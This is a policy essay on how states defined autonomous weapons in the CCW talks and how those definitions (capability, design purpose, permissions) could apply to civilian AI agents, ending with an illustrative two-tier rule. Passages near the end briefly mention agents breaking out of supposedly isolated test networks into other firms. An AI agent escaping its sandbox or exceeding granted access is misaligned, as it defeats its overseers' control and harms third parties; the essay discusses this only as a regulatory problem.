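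The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) defined autonomous weapons by their function. Its *Expert Meeting* (2021), the record of a meeting it held in March 2016, concentrated on autonomy in two "critical functions", selecting targets and attacking them. It does not matter under this definition whether the weapon moves, learns or contains AI. The definition therefore covers weapons already in service, which the ICRC considered an advantage because experience with them could show where the limits should be. In 2021 it added the idea of a general "target profile", such as a heat signature or a shape, which triggers the strike when the weapon's sensors detect a match. Campaigners now use a similar definition. Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) describes autonomous weapons as those that select and engage targets through sensor processing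 instead of human input.

### Supporting a ban on nothing one owns

Each feature that a definition requires makes the category of weapons smaller. Many weapons attack without further human input, but fewer of those are also impossible to stop, and fewer still also learn new behaviour in the field. There may be no weapon with every feature on China's list. No competent commander would want these features anyway, since a weapon that attacks regardless of its target could destroy its owner's forces. Existing law already forbids indiscriminate attacks, so a ban on such a weapon would add little.

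A state with this kind of definition can take a strong public position without limiting its military. In April 2018, the month it submitted its list, China told the CCW that it wanted a short protocol banning the use of fully autonomous lethal weapons. It did not propose banning their development. Human rights groups could count China among the supporters of a ban, but Chinese arms manufacturers had no reason to change their plans. Britain did not support a treaty, but its definition allowed ministers to say that the country had no fully autonomous weapons and no intention of developing them, even though Royal Navy ships carried guns that can detect and shoot at missiles automatically.

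A state may propose a demanding definition in good faith. It might want to prohibit only the most extreme systems and regard missile defences as a settled matter. But the definition and the prohibition are separate decisions. A treaty can define autonomous weapons broadly and prohibit only some of them, as the two-tier approach does. Several states made this point in 2025, when the expert group was divided over a single verb.

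### The quarrel over "identify"

From 2024, the expert group worked on a rolling text, a draft that the group's chair, Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, revised after each round of comments. By the September 2025 session, the draft described a combination of weapons and technological components that "can select and engage a target" without human intervention in those tasks. Earlier drafts also included the verb "identify", and a few delegations wanted it back. *Make It or Break It* (Varella, 2025) describes the dispute in a report for Reaching Critical Will, a disarmament group that monitors the talks.

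The delegations used "identify" in different senses. For some, a weapon identifies a target when it recognises that an object matches a profile. For others, identifying means developing the profile itself, for example by deciding that vehicles of a certain shape and temperature are to be attacked. Researchers from the Asia-Pacific Institute for Law and Security and Utrecht University warned that the second meaning would radically narrow the text, and the ICRC shared their concern. People write the target profiles for many existing autonomous weapons, so a definition that required a weapon to be able to create its own profile would exclude those weapons.

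On the last day of the session, the chair offered a compromise, worded with the ICRC's help, that would restore "identify" and add a subparagraph explaining what it meant. Some delegations liked the idea, while others wanted more time. France warned that defining "identify" could run into the same trouble as the group's attempts to define "lethal", and argued that the characterisation should stay broad. (The group says "characterisation" instead of "definition" because states have not agreed that the wording will be binding.) France and several others also stressed that including a weapon in the characterisation would not prohibit it, since a later part of the text dealt with prohibitions. Stop Killer Robots, in *Box I* (2025), had also asked for a broad characterisation when the session opened.

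The argument over "lethal" was about ten years old by then. China, India, Israel, Russia, the United States and others wanted to keep the word because it was in the group's mandate. Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, Norway, Switzerland and others thought it unnecessary. They pointed out that humanitarian law does not classify weapons by whether they kill, and that a weapon can also injure people or destroy buildings. Varella wondered whether some of the states defending the word wanted to delay negotiations or get a text that covered very few weapons. Those states accepted a common text a year later, which suggests they were not trying to delay, but they may still have wanted a narrow text.

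The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the version dated 18 December, contained compromises on both disputes. ("GGE on LAWS" is the formal abbreviation for the expert group.) The characterisation now covered a "functionally integrated" combination of weapons and components that could "identify, select, and engage a target" without a human operator intervening in those tasks. Three subparagraphs followed:

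- A system still counts if a human operator has set the parameters of its targets.
- A system still counts if people can use it without causing loss of life, for example to destroy objects or cause injury.
- States may later change the characterisation or exclude certain types of system.

The first of these largely dealt with the ICRC's worry without defining "identify". If a weapon counts even when a person has set the parameters, it does not need to be able to set them itself to qualify. The third was useful for getting agreement, but it left every state free to reopen the question.

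### Paragraph 25

The characterisation became paragraph 25 of the draft final report of July 2026. The ICRC (2026) told the group in August that the paragraph was "workable and principled" and that states must not weaken or narrow it, because all the later provisions depended on it. The group's last session, from 31 August to 4 September, nevertheless began with two days of proposals to change it.

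One dispute was over whether to use "to" or "can". The chair suggested describing components that operate together "to identify, select and engage" a target. Britain proposed "can identify, select and engage", and Norway, Canada, Belgium, Japan and others agreed. Israel preferred "to" because it linked the components more clearly to the functions that characterise the system, according to the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), a transcript of the debate on 1 September. "Can" refers to what a weapon is able to do, whereas "to" can suggest what it is for. A drone sold for surveillance might be able to attack on its own without that being its purpose. On 31 August, Ireland had opposed another change, presumably to "designed to", which it said would create a loophole. The United Nations transcript, produced by speech-recognition software, gives the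 proposed wording as "design 2".

Delegations also disagreed about whether to add "with lethal force". Israel, Japan and Greece supported the addition. Belgium objected that it might exclude cyber weapons and other systems that are not inherently lethal. Switzerland proposed "with force" as a compromise, and Norway, Canada and Denmark were willing to accept it.

Another question was how closely the parts of a weapon must be connected. Israel had found the phrase "functionally integrated" too vague and too broad. South Africa supported replacing it with components that "operate together", because a weapon might perform its functions as part of a wider set of systems. The wording matters when, for example, one vehicle carries the radar, another the missiles and a third the computer that matches them, since none of the three is an autonomous weapon on its own.

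On 4 September, a few hours before the group adopted its report, the chair read out the understandings that had guided the group's work. According to the United Nations transcript, he said that the words "is capable of" applied to everything that followed, including the manner of engagement. "Manner of engagement" probably refers to the argument about lethal force, in which case a weapon able to kill would count even on a mission where it destroys only equipment. He also said that the characterisation did not depend on what a system was designed for or on its primary function. The group had considered proposals framed in those terms but had not adopted them.

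The advocates of a capability test had therefore won the argument, but the chair gave his explanation orally, and a future negotiator could dispute how much weight it carries. Turkey, the only state to speak after him, put on record that it regarded paragraph 25 as descriptive and without prejudice to future understandings. The authoritative wording is in the final report, which the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs, or UNODA (2026), lists under the symbol CCW/GGE.1/2026/3. When the chair presented the report the following week, he said the characterisation was meant to "withstand the test of time", according to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, a transcript of the preparatory meeting. The characterisation's third subparagraph, however, allows states to change it.

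### The exception for a specific group of targets

Paragraph 25 also excludes a system from the characterisation when the people planning, deciding on or carrying out the attack have determined the specific target, or a "specific group of targets". The exception closely follows the US directive's category of semi-autonomous weapons, which refers to "specific target groups". Some such exception is necessary, because otherwise every homing missile that adjusts its course after launch might count as autonomous.

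Norway tested the wording on some examples. The system is excluded if the operator has picked one enemy vehicle, identified down to its licence plate. It is also excluded if the operator has picked a convoy of tanks moving down a particular road, even without singling out each tank, because the tanks share a place and a time. But if the operator wants to attack three named enemy fighters in different parts of the battlefield, Norway thought the system should still count as autonomous. Being an enemy combatant or vehicle would not by itself make a target part of a specific group.

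The ICRC, Bangladesh, Panama and Colombia wanted to change the chair's wording from "specific group of targets" to "group of specific targets". In the convoy example, their version would require a person to have determined every tank, while the chair's would require a person to determine only the convoy and would let the weapon select which tank to hit. Bangladesh argued that human control should extend to the specific targets, not just to a category. South Korea was prepared to accept the chair's wording if the group recorded a common understanding of it.

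On 4 September the chair explained that a specific group is one the personnel have determined themselves, such as a particular formation they have identified. A category or class of targets within which the system decides what to attack does not qualify, so an operator cannot avoid the characterisation by declaring "all tanks in this valley" to be the group. The explanation does not settle Norway's example of the three fighters, because the personnel have determined all three but the fighters are not together.

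The delay between choosing a target and striking it was a harder problem. Ireland called the exception a loophole, because an operator's assessment of a target becomes less reliable the longer the weapon travels or waits. By the time a drone arrives, the convoy may have turned off the road and a school bus may be there instead. Brazil therefore proposed requiring the operator to determine the moment and circumstances of the attack as well. Singapore replied that nobody can determine circumstances in advance, because the weather changes and the enemy reacts. It suggested that operators take the "anticipated circumstances" into account. Israel opposed any mention of the moment of engagement, arguing that the essential question was who had chosen the target.

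China objected that armies have used weapons triggered by something in their surroundings since the First World War. The user of such a weapon cannot know when it will fire, so requiring the user to determine the moment would bring many non-autonomous weapons into the characterisation. If China had mines in mind, the objection is odd, because someone who lays a mine has not determined a specific target either. The exception would therefore not apply to mines with or without a condition about timing.

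The exception makes paragraph 25 less purely a test of capability than the chair's explanation suggests. A weapon's capabilities are fixed before anyone uses it, but the exception depends on whether someone has chosen a specific target for a particular attack. A munition that can search for targets by itself is capable of autonomy. Yet it may fall outside the characterisation when its crew sends it against one vehicle they have already found, and inside it on the next mission. New Zealand seems to have noticed this, because it asked that the sentence not exempt "such systems or uses" from otherwise relevant safeguards.

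### Four weapons under four definitions

The practical differences between these definitions are clearest with real weapons. The simplest is a landmine, which a person buries and leaves. It explodes in response to weight or another trigger, and its target profile might be as crude as "anything heavier than a child".

Many warships carry a last line of defence against missiles. The best-known system is the American Phalanx, a rapid-firing gun with its own radar, in service since 1980. In automatic mode it detects an incoming missile, evaluates whether it is a threat, tracks it and fires, all without an order. The crew supervises and can stop it, but has only seconds to do so.

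A loitering munition is a small aircraft that circles over an area and then crashes into its target. Israel's Harpy, which dates from the late 1980s, attacks air-defence radars. Its crew programs a search area and the kinds of signal to look for. When a radar of the right kind switches on, the Harpy dives at it.

The last example is common in the war in Ukraine. A pilot flies a drone by video link, finds a vehicle and marks it on the screen. Image-tracking software then steers the drone over the final stretch, often a few hundred metres, so it can still hit the vehicle if jamming cuts the link.

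No state has published rulings on these four cases under paragraph 25, so the entries below are inferences from the wording of each definition.

| Weapon | Former British definition | China's five features (2018) | Red Cross definition | Paragraph 25 (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landmine | No | No | Yes | Disputed |
| Ship's missile defence | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Radar-seeking loitering munition | No | No | Yes | Yes |
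| Drone that guides itself in the final phase | No | No | No | No |
| **Weapons covered** | **0** | **0** | **3** | **2 or 3** |

The British definition covers none of the four, because they cannot understand a commander's intent. The landmine comes closest to meeting the Chinese list and falls outside it only because it cannot learn. It is lethal, it acts without human control, in many cases nobody can safely switch it off, and it can kill a farmer as easily as a soldier.

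The Red Cross definition covers the landmine because something that matches a profile sets off the attack. Whether paragraph 25 also covers it depends on whether a pressure plate can "identify" anything. It can if identifying only means responding to an object that fits the profile. States that consider this absurd could use the third subparagraph to exclude mines, which have their own rules under the CCW and the 1997 mine ban treaty. The US directive would give the same results as paragraph 25, except that it explicitly excludes mines.

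The Harpy counts when its crew sends it to look for any radar of a certain type. The exception may apply if the crew has located a particular radar and sends the Harpy to destroy it. The self-guiding drone falls outside both definitions because the pilot chose the target vehicle. It would meet both if its software could search for another target after losing the one the pilot marked, but an observer on the ground would see no difference between the two versions.

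### Five levels of agent

Mitchell and colleagues grade agents by how much a model controls the program around it. An imaginary program for customer complaints shows how their five levels work:

1. **Simple processor.** The model summarises each complaint and the program prints the summary. Nothing the model produces affects what the program does next.
2. **Router.** The model's output decides which of two paths the program follows, such as sending the complaint to the refunds desk or to technical support. People have written both paths.
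3. **Tool call.** The model chooses a function and the details to put into it, for example looking up an order under a certain number.
4. **Multi-step agent.** The model also decides whether to continue. It might look up the order, check the delivery record and issue a refund, using functions that people have provided, until it judges the complaint resolved.
5. **Fully autonomous agent.** The model writes new code and the program runs it. People no longer decide in advance which functions exist.

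Mitchell and colleagues' table lists who is in control at each level. People and the system share control in changing proportions at the three middle levels, and the table lists only the system at the top. They acknowledge that researchers have not agreed on the details of such scales and that people can combine systems of different levels into one workflow.

The scale is easy to check, since a programmer can usually find a system's level by reading its code. But it does not rank systems by how much damage they could do. The sample code for the top level takes a user's request, creates code from it and executes that code, without a loop. A chatbot that writes three lines of code to calculate an average, and runs them in an environment with no access to files or the internet, would therefore seem to qualify as fully autonomous. A fourth-level agent with a ready-made function for transferring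 money would rank below that chatbot, however much it could transfer.

Feng, McDonald and Zhang proposed a rival scheme in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025), also with five levels, each describing the role left to the user. An operator directs the work, and the agent helps on request. A collaborator shares the planning and the work with the agent. A consultant lets the agent lead and gives advice when the agent requests it. An approver is needed only for certain decisions, such as risky actions or obstacles the agent cannot get past. An observer can only watch and press an emergency stop.

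They treat autonomy as a design choice separate from ability, so a very capable agent can need its user's consent at every step and a poor one can run unattended. The chatbot that calculates an average would rank low on their scale if the user directs each request, and the agent that moves money would rank high if nobody has to approve the transfers. This ordering seems closer to what worries people about agents. But the level is harder to establish from the code alone, because a user who is supposed to approve each action may click "yes" without reading.

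### Four programs under three definitions

The weapons debate suggests two tests for a fully autonomous agent, and the user-role scheme suggests a third. A capability test would cover any agent able to write and run new code, as the top level of Mitchell and colleagues' scale does. A design-purpose test would cover agents that their developers built to complete work without human approval. A permissions test would cover any agent that the person or company running it had allowed to run its own code without approval.

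Four programs illustrate the differences. The first is a script that copies a company's files to a backup server every night. It contains no AI model and runs the same commands each time. The second is a coding assistant that needs the programmer's approval for each change or command it proposes. The third is the same assistant after the programmer has switched those approvals off. Commercial products offer both modes. Anthropic's Claude Code, for example, normally requests permission before it edits files or runs most commands, but a start-up option with the word "dangerously" in its name skips the requests. The fourth is an agent given a large task, such as rewriting an old accounting system, and left for several days to run whatever code it writes.

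| Program | Capability | Design purpose | Permissions granted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scheduled script | No | No | No |
| Coding assistant that asks before acting | Yes | No | No |
| Same assistant, approvals switched off | Yes | No | Yes |
| Agent left running for days | Yes | Depends on how its developer describes it | Yes |
| **Programs covered** | **3** | **0 or 1** | **2** |

None of the three tests covers the script, because it is not an AI agent. Like a landmine, it is a simple device that acts without anyone present. A definition that covered every program acting without approval would include it, along with most of the software that keeps banks and power stations running. Requiring the system to write its own code excludes these programs. Applied to weapons, the same requirement would have excluded landmines from the Red Cross definition.

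The capability test covers both the cautious assistant and the unsupervised one, because switching off approvals does not change what the assistant can do. It would also cover the chatbot with its three lines of code, because by 2026 the leading models could all write code, and connecting one to a program that runs the code takes little work. A ban based on this test would prohibit tools that programmers use every day under close supervision.

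States could accept a capability test for weapons because paragraph 25 does not prohibit any weapon. France could argue for a broad characterisation knowing that later paragraphs would separate lawful systems from unlawful ones. Mitchell and colleagues instead recommend that developers not build any system that meets their definition of fully autonomous, with no later step to exempt a harmless coding tool.

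The narrower definition in their introduction, "capable of writing and executing their own code beyond predefined constraints", would exclude the chatbot in its sealed environment, but it raises the same question as "is capable of" in paragraph 25. If "capable" governs the whole phrase, an agent is fully autonomous whenever it could get past its limits, including limits its developer believed to be secure. The agents that broke into Hugging Face would then have been fully autonomous all along. If "capable" applies only to what the developer has allowed, they were semi-autonomous until they escaped.

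A test based on design purpose has the opposite fault, because a company could avoid it by describing its product as an assistant and recommending that customers review its work. The assistant with its approvals switched off would be legal because its developer built it to request approval and only provided a way to turn the requests off. The agent left running for days would count only if its developer had advertised it for unattended work, and no developer would do that after a ban. Courts can also examine internal documents and product design, so the test would have some value, but it would still depend on proving what a company had intended for a product with many uses. The states that insisted on "can" in Geneva were closing this loophole for arms manufacturers, which have fewer customers and fewer plausible civilian explanations than software companies.

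The permissions test sorts the four programs most sensibly. It exempts the supervised assistant and covers the two cases in which nobody checks the code before it runs. It also resembles the exception in paragraph 25, because both depend on what a person decided before the system began to act. The test would need to distinguish degrees of permission, since running code in a sealed environment is very different from running it on a hospital's live servers.

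However, the test applies to how someone runs an agent, whereas Mitchell and colleagues want developers not to build certain agents. The assistant on the second line of the table is the same product as the one on the third, and a customer, not the developer, moved it from one line to the other. Often there is no single developer either. One company trains the model, another writes the scaffold and the customer supplies the tools, much as one vehicle may carry the radar and another the missiles.

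A rule for developers could still use permissions if it applied to the settings they offer, for example by forbidding them to sell an agent that lets customers switch off approvals. This would restrict development, but more narrowly than Mitchell and colleagues propose. It would do little about scaffolds that customers write themselves, because those customers can leave out the approval step.

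## Separating banned uses from permitted ones when the technology is shared

If a law stopped companies from selling agents with the approvals switched off, the models and scaffolds would still be on sale, because customers need them for other work. Weapons negotiators have faced the same problem with cameras, chips and software. The tracking program that lets a small drone follow and film a cyclist could also steer an explosive into a car. States that wanted to prohibit the weapon had to find a way to do so without restricting the makers of its parts.

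### Civilian parts in military drones

Much of the technology that makes modern weapons autonomous began as civilian work. In *AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons Risk Geopolitical Instability and Threaten AI Research*, Simmons-Edler, Badman and colleagues (2024) point out that building a tracked vehicle able to drive itself, detect enemy troops and fire on them would only require extending methods developed for self-driving cars and computer vision. Most of the software is free to download, and many engineers can adapt it, though fitting it to a particular weapon still takes considerable work.

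Autonomous drones need only modest computing hardware. Chatbots run on large clusters of expensive processors, but a drone has to carry its own computer, so it needs a small, low-power chip, as a warehouse robot does. Simmons-Edler and colleagues give the example of the V-Bat, a drone that can fly in autonomous swarms. The manufacturer's published requirements match Nvidia's Jetson Orin NX, a module that went on sale in 2023 and is made with a 2018 manufacturing process. The module's performance is far below the US threshold for export restrictions. Russia's Lancet loitering munition tracks its targets with an older module from the same Jetson family.

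Ukraine now uses such modules at scale. *The LLM Mirage* (Gupta and Reddie, 2026) reports that Ukrainian forces run small models on Jetson Orin hardware about one-fourteenth as powerful as Nvidia's H200, a data-centre chip. The models have millions of parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network), roughly a thousandth as many as the smallest large language models. In December 2024 Nvidia cut the price of its entry-level Orin developer kit to $249. That price excludes the camera, integration and testing, but it suggests that computing power no longer makes an autonomous drone expensive.

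A ban on parts would have to cover components found in farm drones and delivery robots. Restricting only more powerful systems does not help. Gupta and Reddie criticise American rules that defined dangerous AI by the amount of computing used to train it, because a small model that recognises tanks falls far below any such threshold.

Governments that had civilian AI industries, or hoped to build them, saw early that a weapons ban could also restrict civilian work. Under the CCW's 2019 guiding principles, measures on autonomous weapons should not hamper progress in peaceful uses of the technology or access to them. Human Rights Watch had offered a narrower reassurance in 2016, that a ban would cover research only if the technology could be used solely in fully autonomous weapons or the researchers explicitly intended it for them. That would protect a university laboratory working on image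 recognition. It would also let the laboratory's results pass freely to an arms manufacturer, so in practice the ban would apply only once someone connected the recognition software to a weapon.

### What military demand does to civilian research

Simmons-Edler and colleagues argue that autonomous weapons will harm civilian AI, which is what states worried a ban would do. If the weapons become central to national defence, governments will treat machine learning and robotics as defence technologies. Countries with a lead will try to keep it through export controls, visa bans and checks on what scientists may publish. Research money will move towards subjects with military uses, and companies will come under pressure to take defence contracts.

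By 2024, the United States had already barred some Chinese researchers and blacklisted several Chinese universities over AI weapons work. Simmons-Edler and colleagues also cite the case of Qian Xuesen, a rocket scientist whom the United States expelled early in the Cold War and who then led China's rocket programme. They expect new restrictions to fail in the same way, because the code and expertise have already spread around the world.

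These examples show that governments restrict researchers for security reasons, but they do not show that autonomous weapons are the main cause. American controls on advanced chips also reflect fears about cyberattacks and biological weapons. The US government has also loosened restrictions, with commercial interests outweighing military ones at least for a time. According to Gupta and Reddie, the Department of Commerce announced in 2025 that it would rescind a framework controlling exports of chips and trained models, less than four months after issuing it. In December of that year, the administration approved sales of H200 chips to selected Chinese customers in return for a share of the revenue.

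Simmons-Edler and colleagues usefully propose regulating weapons research and military datasets while leaving general models and chips unregulated, since they expect the quality of military data to limit how well the weapons work. Gupta and Reddie describe one such dataset, a collection of images of Chinese origin for training software to find the radars and missile components on American and allied destroyers. It has few obvious civilian uses, but data of this kind would be hard to keep from an army that wanted it, because anyone can photograph a warship in port.

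### Two tiers

The talks gradually settled on a two-tier approach, which Switzerland described at the September 2026 session as "clear prohibitions of certain systems and effective regulations of others", according to a United Nations transcript. Both tiers depend on what a weapon does and how people use it, rather than on which chip or algorithm it contains, so civilian technology falls outside the rule.

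The December 2025 draft by the Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems shows one way to separate banned uses from permitted ones. It prohibited the use of autonomous weapons that cause unnecessary suffering, are inherently indiscriminate or otherwise cannot comply with humanitarian law. It also prohibited using any autonomous weapon where nobody could anticipate and limit its effects as the law requires. For the remaining weapons, it listed limits on the types of target, the duration and area of an operation, and the number of attacks a system could make on its own.

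The approach attracted states that disagreed about almost everything else because it let them postpone deciding which weapons belonged in which tier, and they still have not decided. The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026) reports that the Swiss chair of the November conference said afterwards that the new mandate would help determine which weapons to ban and which to permit. The draft's prohibitions also largely repeated existing law, so an army that obeyed them would have given up very little.

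### The Red Cross's two prohibitions

The ICRC wants the upper tier to go further. Since 2021 it has urged states to prohibit unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that target people, and it repeated both calls after the conference, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026).

The ICRC defines an unpredictable weapon as one whose effects its users cannot sufficiently understand, predict or explain. A munition that kept learning after launch and changed what it counted as a target would be an obvious candidate. In its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the ICRC accepted that the July draft went a long way towards prohibiting such weapons. The draft banned weapons whose effects nobody could anticipate and limit, and supported the ban by requiring systems to be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable.

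No version of the prohibition on targeting people appeared in the draft. The ICRC proposed to ban the development and use of systems "triggered by the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons", or whose target profile represents a person. The first phrase comes almost word for word from the definition of an anti-personnel mine in the 1997 mine ban treaty. The ICRC gave three reasons:

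- It could hardly imagine a realistic battle in which such a weapon would not endanger civilians or soldiers who were wounded or surrendering.
- Police forces might adopt the weapons, although human rights law allows them to use force only as a last resort.
- Armed groups and criminals could acquire or modify them.

A commander might dispute the claim about realistic battles by pointing to a night attack across open ground that civilians left months ago. Even there, the weapon would have to detect that a soldier had dropped his rifle and raised his hands.

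The ICRC's prohibition separates civilian from military technology unusually well. A self-driving car needs software that detects people so that it can avoid them, and a rescue drone uses similar software to find them. The rule would allow the software but prohibit using its output as the signal to attack. It would not protect everyone, because a weapon whose target profile represents only a tank would still kill the crew.

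For the weapons that remain lawful, the ICRC would allow attacks only on objects that are military "by nature", such as tanks, warships, missiles and military radars. Other objects are targets only while an army uses them, so a civilian bus that carries troops in the morning may be carrying civilians again by the time the weapon strikes. The December draft included a version of this restriction, but it was no longer in the chair's July draft. The ICRC also wants limits on how long, how widely and how often a system operates, and has recommended keeping such weapons away from places where civilians are present.

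### What the group cut in September 2026

The expert group made further cuts at its last session, beyond those to ethics and human rights law. Human Rights Watch reported that the final text no longer referred to design and development, or to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability.

On 3 September the chair explained why he had deleted a paragraph from an earlier draft. According to Austria, the paragraph dealt with manufacturing, among other things. It probably descended from the December clause under which states would refrain from making, acquiring, stockpiling or transferring autonomous weapons that could not comply with humanitarian law. Some delegations rejected the word "shall" because it sounded like a treaty. The chair thought "should" would be worse, since it might suggest that existing obligations were optional, so he removed the paragraph and left the matter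 to future negotiations. Austria and Brazil said they regretted the deletion. Armenia would have liked the text to address transfers and the risk of weapons being diverted to other users.

The four technical terms were absent from the December draft but appeared in the July one. On 3 September the chair was apparently still trying to save them. He acknowledged that some delegations did not regard certain terms as agreed in humanitarian law or as having a shared meaning, and he added wording to clarify them. The group adopted a text without the four terms. When the chair presented it the following week, he said that the safeguards still rested on a requirement that people can understand a weapon's use and its anticipated effects, according to a United Nations transcript.

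The objecting states had a reasonable technical point, because engineers often cannot explain why a neural network classified an image as it did, and a strict duty to explain could exclude accurate systems along with poor ones. But testers can measure reliability, and investigators need traceability to reconstruct an attack. A general requirement that people can understand the weapon helps them much less.

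The removal of the words "design" and "development" affects dual use most directly, because they would have extended the rule to laboratories and factories. To make sure nothing else in the report did so, Turkey stated for the record shortly before the adoption that the report must not affect "legitimate research, development and industrial activities" or require anyone to share proprietary technology, source code or training data, according to a United Nations transcript. Turkey also had an arms industry to protect. It makes the Kargu-2, which Simmons-Edler and colleagues describe as one of the leading loitering munitions able to pick out individual people by facial recognition. The ICRC's prohibition on targeting people would apply to a weapon used in that way.

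Austria complained that a few delegations had made fundamental changes at the last minute. It is hard to say how much of this came from concern for civilian industry, since a state that wants freedom to develop weapons would ask for the same deletion as one that wants to protect its software companies. Russia, one of the states that Human Rights Watch blamed, gave a broader reason, telling the conference's preparatory meeting that it saw no convincing argument for any preventive restriction.

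Even with these cuts, states can still address design when they buy weapons. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute briefed delegates on procurement in March 2026. According to the summary published by UNODA, procurement is the stage at which armed forces specify how people will interact with a system and carry out legal reviews. A ministry can refuse to buy an unreliable weapon whatever the treaty text leaves out, but it can also decide not to ask about reliability.

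### The ban on blinding lasers

States had separated a weapon from a useful technology before, when they added a protocol on blinding lasers to the CCW in October 1995. By then lasers were common in surgery, surveying and telecommunications, and armies used them to measure distances and guide bombs. Laser weapons meant to damage eyesight existed as prototypes, but no army had used them widely.

The protocol forbids states to use or transfer laser weapons "specifically designed" to cause permanent blindness, even if blinding is only one of their combat functions. It covers damage to the naked eye or to an eye behind ordinary glasses. A lawful rangefinder may therefore blind a soldier who is looking through binoculars, and the protocol expressly excludes such incidental injuries from the ban. The protocol also has a second tier, which requires armies to take feasible precautions against blinding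 people with their other lasers, including by training their troops.

The protocol on blinding laser weapons has successfully separated the banned use of lasers from permitted ones. Armies still use laser rangefinders and have since developed lasers that burn through drones, and the ban has not disrupted the civilian laser industry. Campaigners therefore cite the protocol as proof that states can ban a weapon early without suppressing the technology behind it.

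Rebecca Crootof, an American legal scholar, argued in 2015 that the protocol on blinding lasers is a poor precedent for autonomous weapons. In her analysis, a weapons ban is more likely to succeed if armies have other means of doing the same job, if everyone understands the weapon's effects, if armies do not yet have the weapon, and if the ban is narrow enough for states to know what they are giving up. Blinding lasers met these conditions, but autonomous weapons mostly do not, because they promise large military advantages, they take many forms, and several armies already had them by Crootof's definition.

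Human Rights Watch acknowledged in its 2016 report that the two technologies differ. It thought the difference made a ban more urgent, because states have more reason to act early against a weapon that could transform warfare than against one that could only add a cruel kind of injury. It also stressed what the two have in common, above all the public revulsion they provoke and the danger that they will spread.

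This reply addresses whether states should ban autonomous weapons, while Crootof mainly argues about whether they will. The later history of the talks supports her. The protocol was also easier to draft, which neither side's argument fully accounts for, because it prohibits a single result. Its text defines blindness clinically, as eyesight worse than 20/200 on the standard chart in both eyes. Autonomy is a means that can lead to very different results, such as destroying a missile or killing a child. The ICRC's proposal on weapons that target people comes closest to the protocol's method, since it isolates one use that almost nobody needs for civilian purposes.

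### When the feared system is also the product

Without its warhead, an autonomous drone is a self-flying camera that a farmer might buy. Removing the dangerous part of a software agent is harder, because customers pay for agents that write and run code unsupervised, which is the behaviour Mitchell and colleagues want developers to forgo. A harmless agent and an alarming one may differ only in the passwords and permissions people have given them, as with the coding assistant and its approvals.

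The distinctions that specialists suggest for weapons do not work well for agents. Training data does not distinguish dangerous agents from useful ones, because developers train both on the same text and code. Gupta and Reddie propose a definition of AI weaponisation that includes any system with the "objective immediate capability" to cause harm, whatever its developer intended. They give the example of a system that can generate exploits for unknown software flaws. Under this definition, a general coding model would become a weapon once it could generate such exploits, even if a company's security staff used it to find and repair flaws in their own software.

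A developer can also divide uses by contract, as Anthropic tried to do in its dispute with the Pentagon. A law could make such divisions binding on everyone. The weapons talks are more helpful here, because the limits on lawful weapons can be adapted quite easily to civilian agents. A limit on mission length becomes a limit on running time, a limit on geographical area becomes a list of permitted computer systems, and a maximum number of attacks becomes a maximum number of payments or deletions.

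### An illustrative rule for agents

The following illustrative wording applies the ICRC's two-tier structure to civilian agents. It does not come from any government or campaign.

> No one may run an agent, or supply one for the purpose, if (a) the person running it cannot anticipate and limit its effects, or (b) it makes the final decision to dismiss a person from work or to refuse them medical care or a welfare benefit. Anyone who runs any other agent that executes its own code without step-by-step approval must list the systems it may change, cap its running time and spending, keep a record that the agent cannot alter, and be able to stop it. Researchers may study prohibited agents on isolated machines, on the smallest scale that their purpose allows.

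The exemption follows the December 2025 weapons draft, which would have let states keep a minimum number of unlawful weapons for training and for developing countermeasures.

A rule for dual-use technology should be able to permit one use of a product and ban another. For example, a programmer might let a coding assistant with its approvals switched off work for two hours on a copy of her company's code, on a machine with no connection to anything else. She can list what it may change and throw the copy away if the result is bad, so the restricted tier applies and she may go ahead. If a hospital gives the same assistant an administrator's password to the live servers that hold patients' records, nobody there can tell beforehand what its code will do to those servers, so the prohibition applies. Most of the responsibility falls on the hospital, and the developer is liable only if it supplied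 the assistant for that purpose.

A courier company's agent reads delivery records every night and ends the contracts of couriers whose ratings have dropped. It uses functions that people wrote rather than writing its own code, so it would probably rank at the fourth of Mitchell and colleagues' five levels, below the point where they would stop development. The illustrative rule still prohibits it because of what it decides, assuming that ending a courier's contract counts as dismissal. If the agent only recommends and a manager decides, the prohibition no longer applies, and the restricted tier doesn't apply either because the agent writes no code.

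In the hardest case, which resembles OpenAI's test in July 2026, a company tests agents' hacking ability on a network it believes is isolated, and the agents break into another firm. The research exemption covers the test only while the network stays isolated. Whether the company has also broken the prohibition depends on whether it could have anticipated and limited what the agents did. The answer looks obvious after an escape, but hardly any company would have said beforehand that it could not control its own experiment.

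Weapons commanders would face the same difficulty under a ban on effects that nobody can anticipate. The July draft therefore supported that ban with requirements for predictability and reliability, which testers could check before an attack. States removed these requirements, among other terms, in September. A rule for agents would need an equivalent, such as requiring an independent team to try to break out of the test network before the agents are switched on. Without such a check, the prohibition would mostly serve to assign blame afterwards.

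### Laws that restrict a function

Some legislatures have already restricted certain uses of AI without restricting the technology itself. Since February 2025, the European Union's AI Act has prohibited companies from selling or using AI in the EU to score people on their social behaviour in ways that lead to unjustified treatment, for example, or to build facial recognition databases by collecting pictures indiscriminately from the internet.

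The EU AI Act bans employers and schools from using AI to infer people's emotions from their faces or voices, except for medical or safety reasons. A camera that detects when a lorry driver is falling asleep remains legal because the Act does not treat tiredness as an emotion. Much the same camera and software would be illegal if an employer used them to find out which office workers looked bored. Legislators could therefore restrict emotion recognition in workplaces and schools without deciding whether the technology itself was dangerous.

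Other rules depend on whether a person takes part in the decision. The Act prohibits AI that predicts whether someone will commit a crime if it relies solely on profiling or personality traits, but not if it supports a human assessment already based on verifiable facts. In September 2026 California adopted a law against firing workers based solely on an AI's decision. Breadth had been an obstacle to an earlier bill on automated employment decisions, as it was in the weapons talks. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed that bill in October 2025, partly because it placed notice requirements on businesses that used even innocuous tools.

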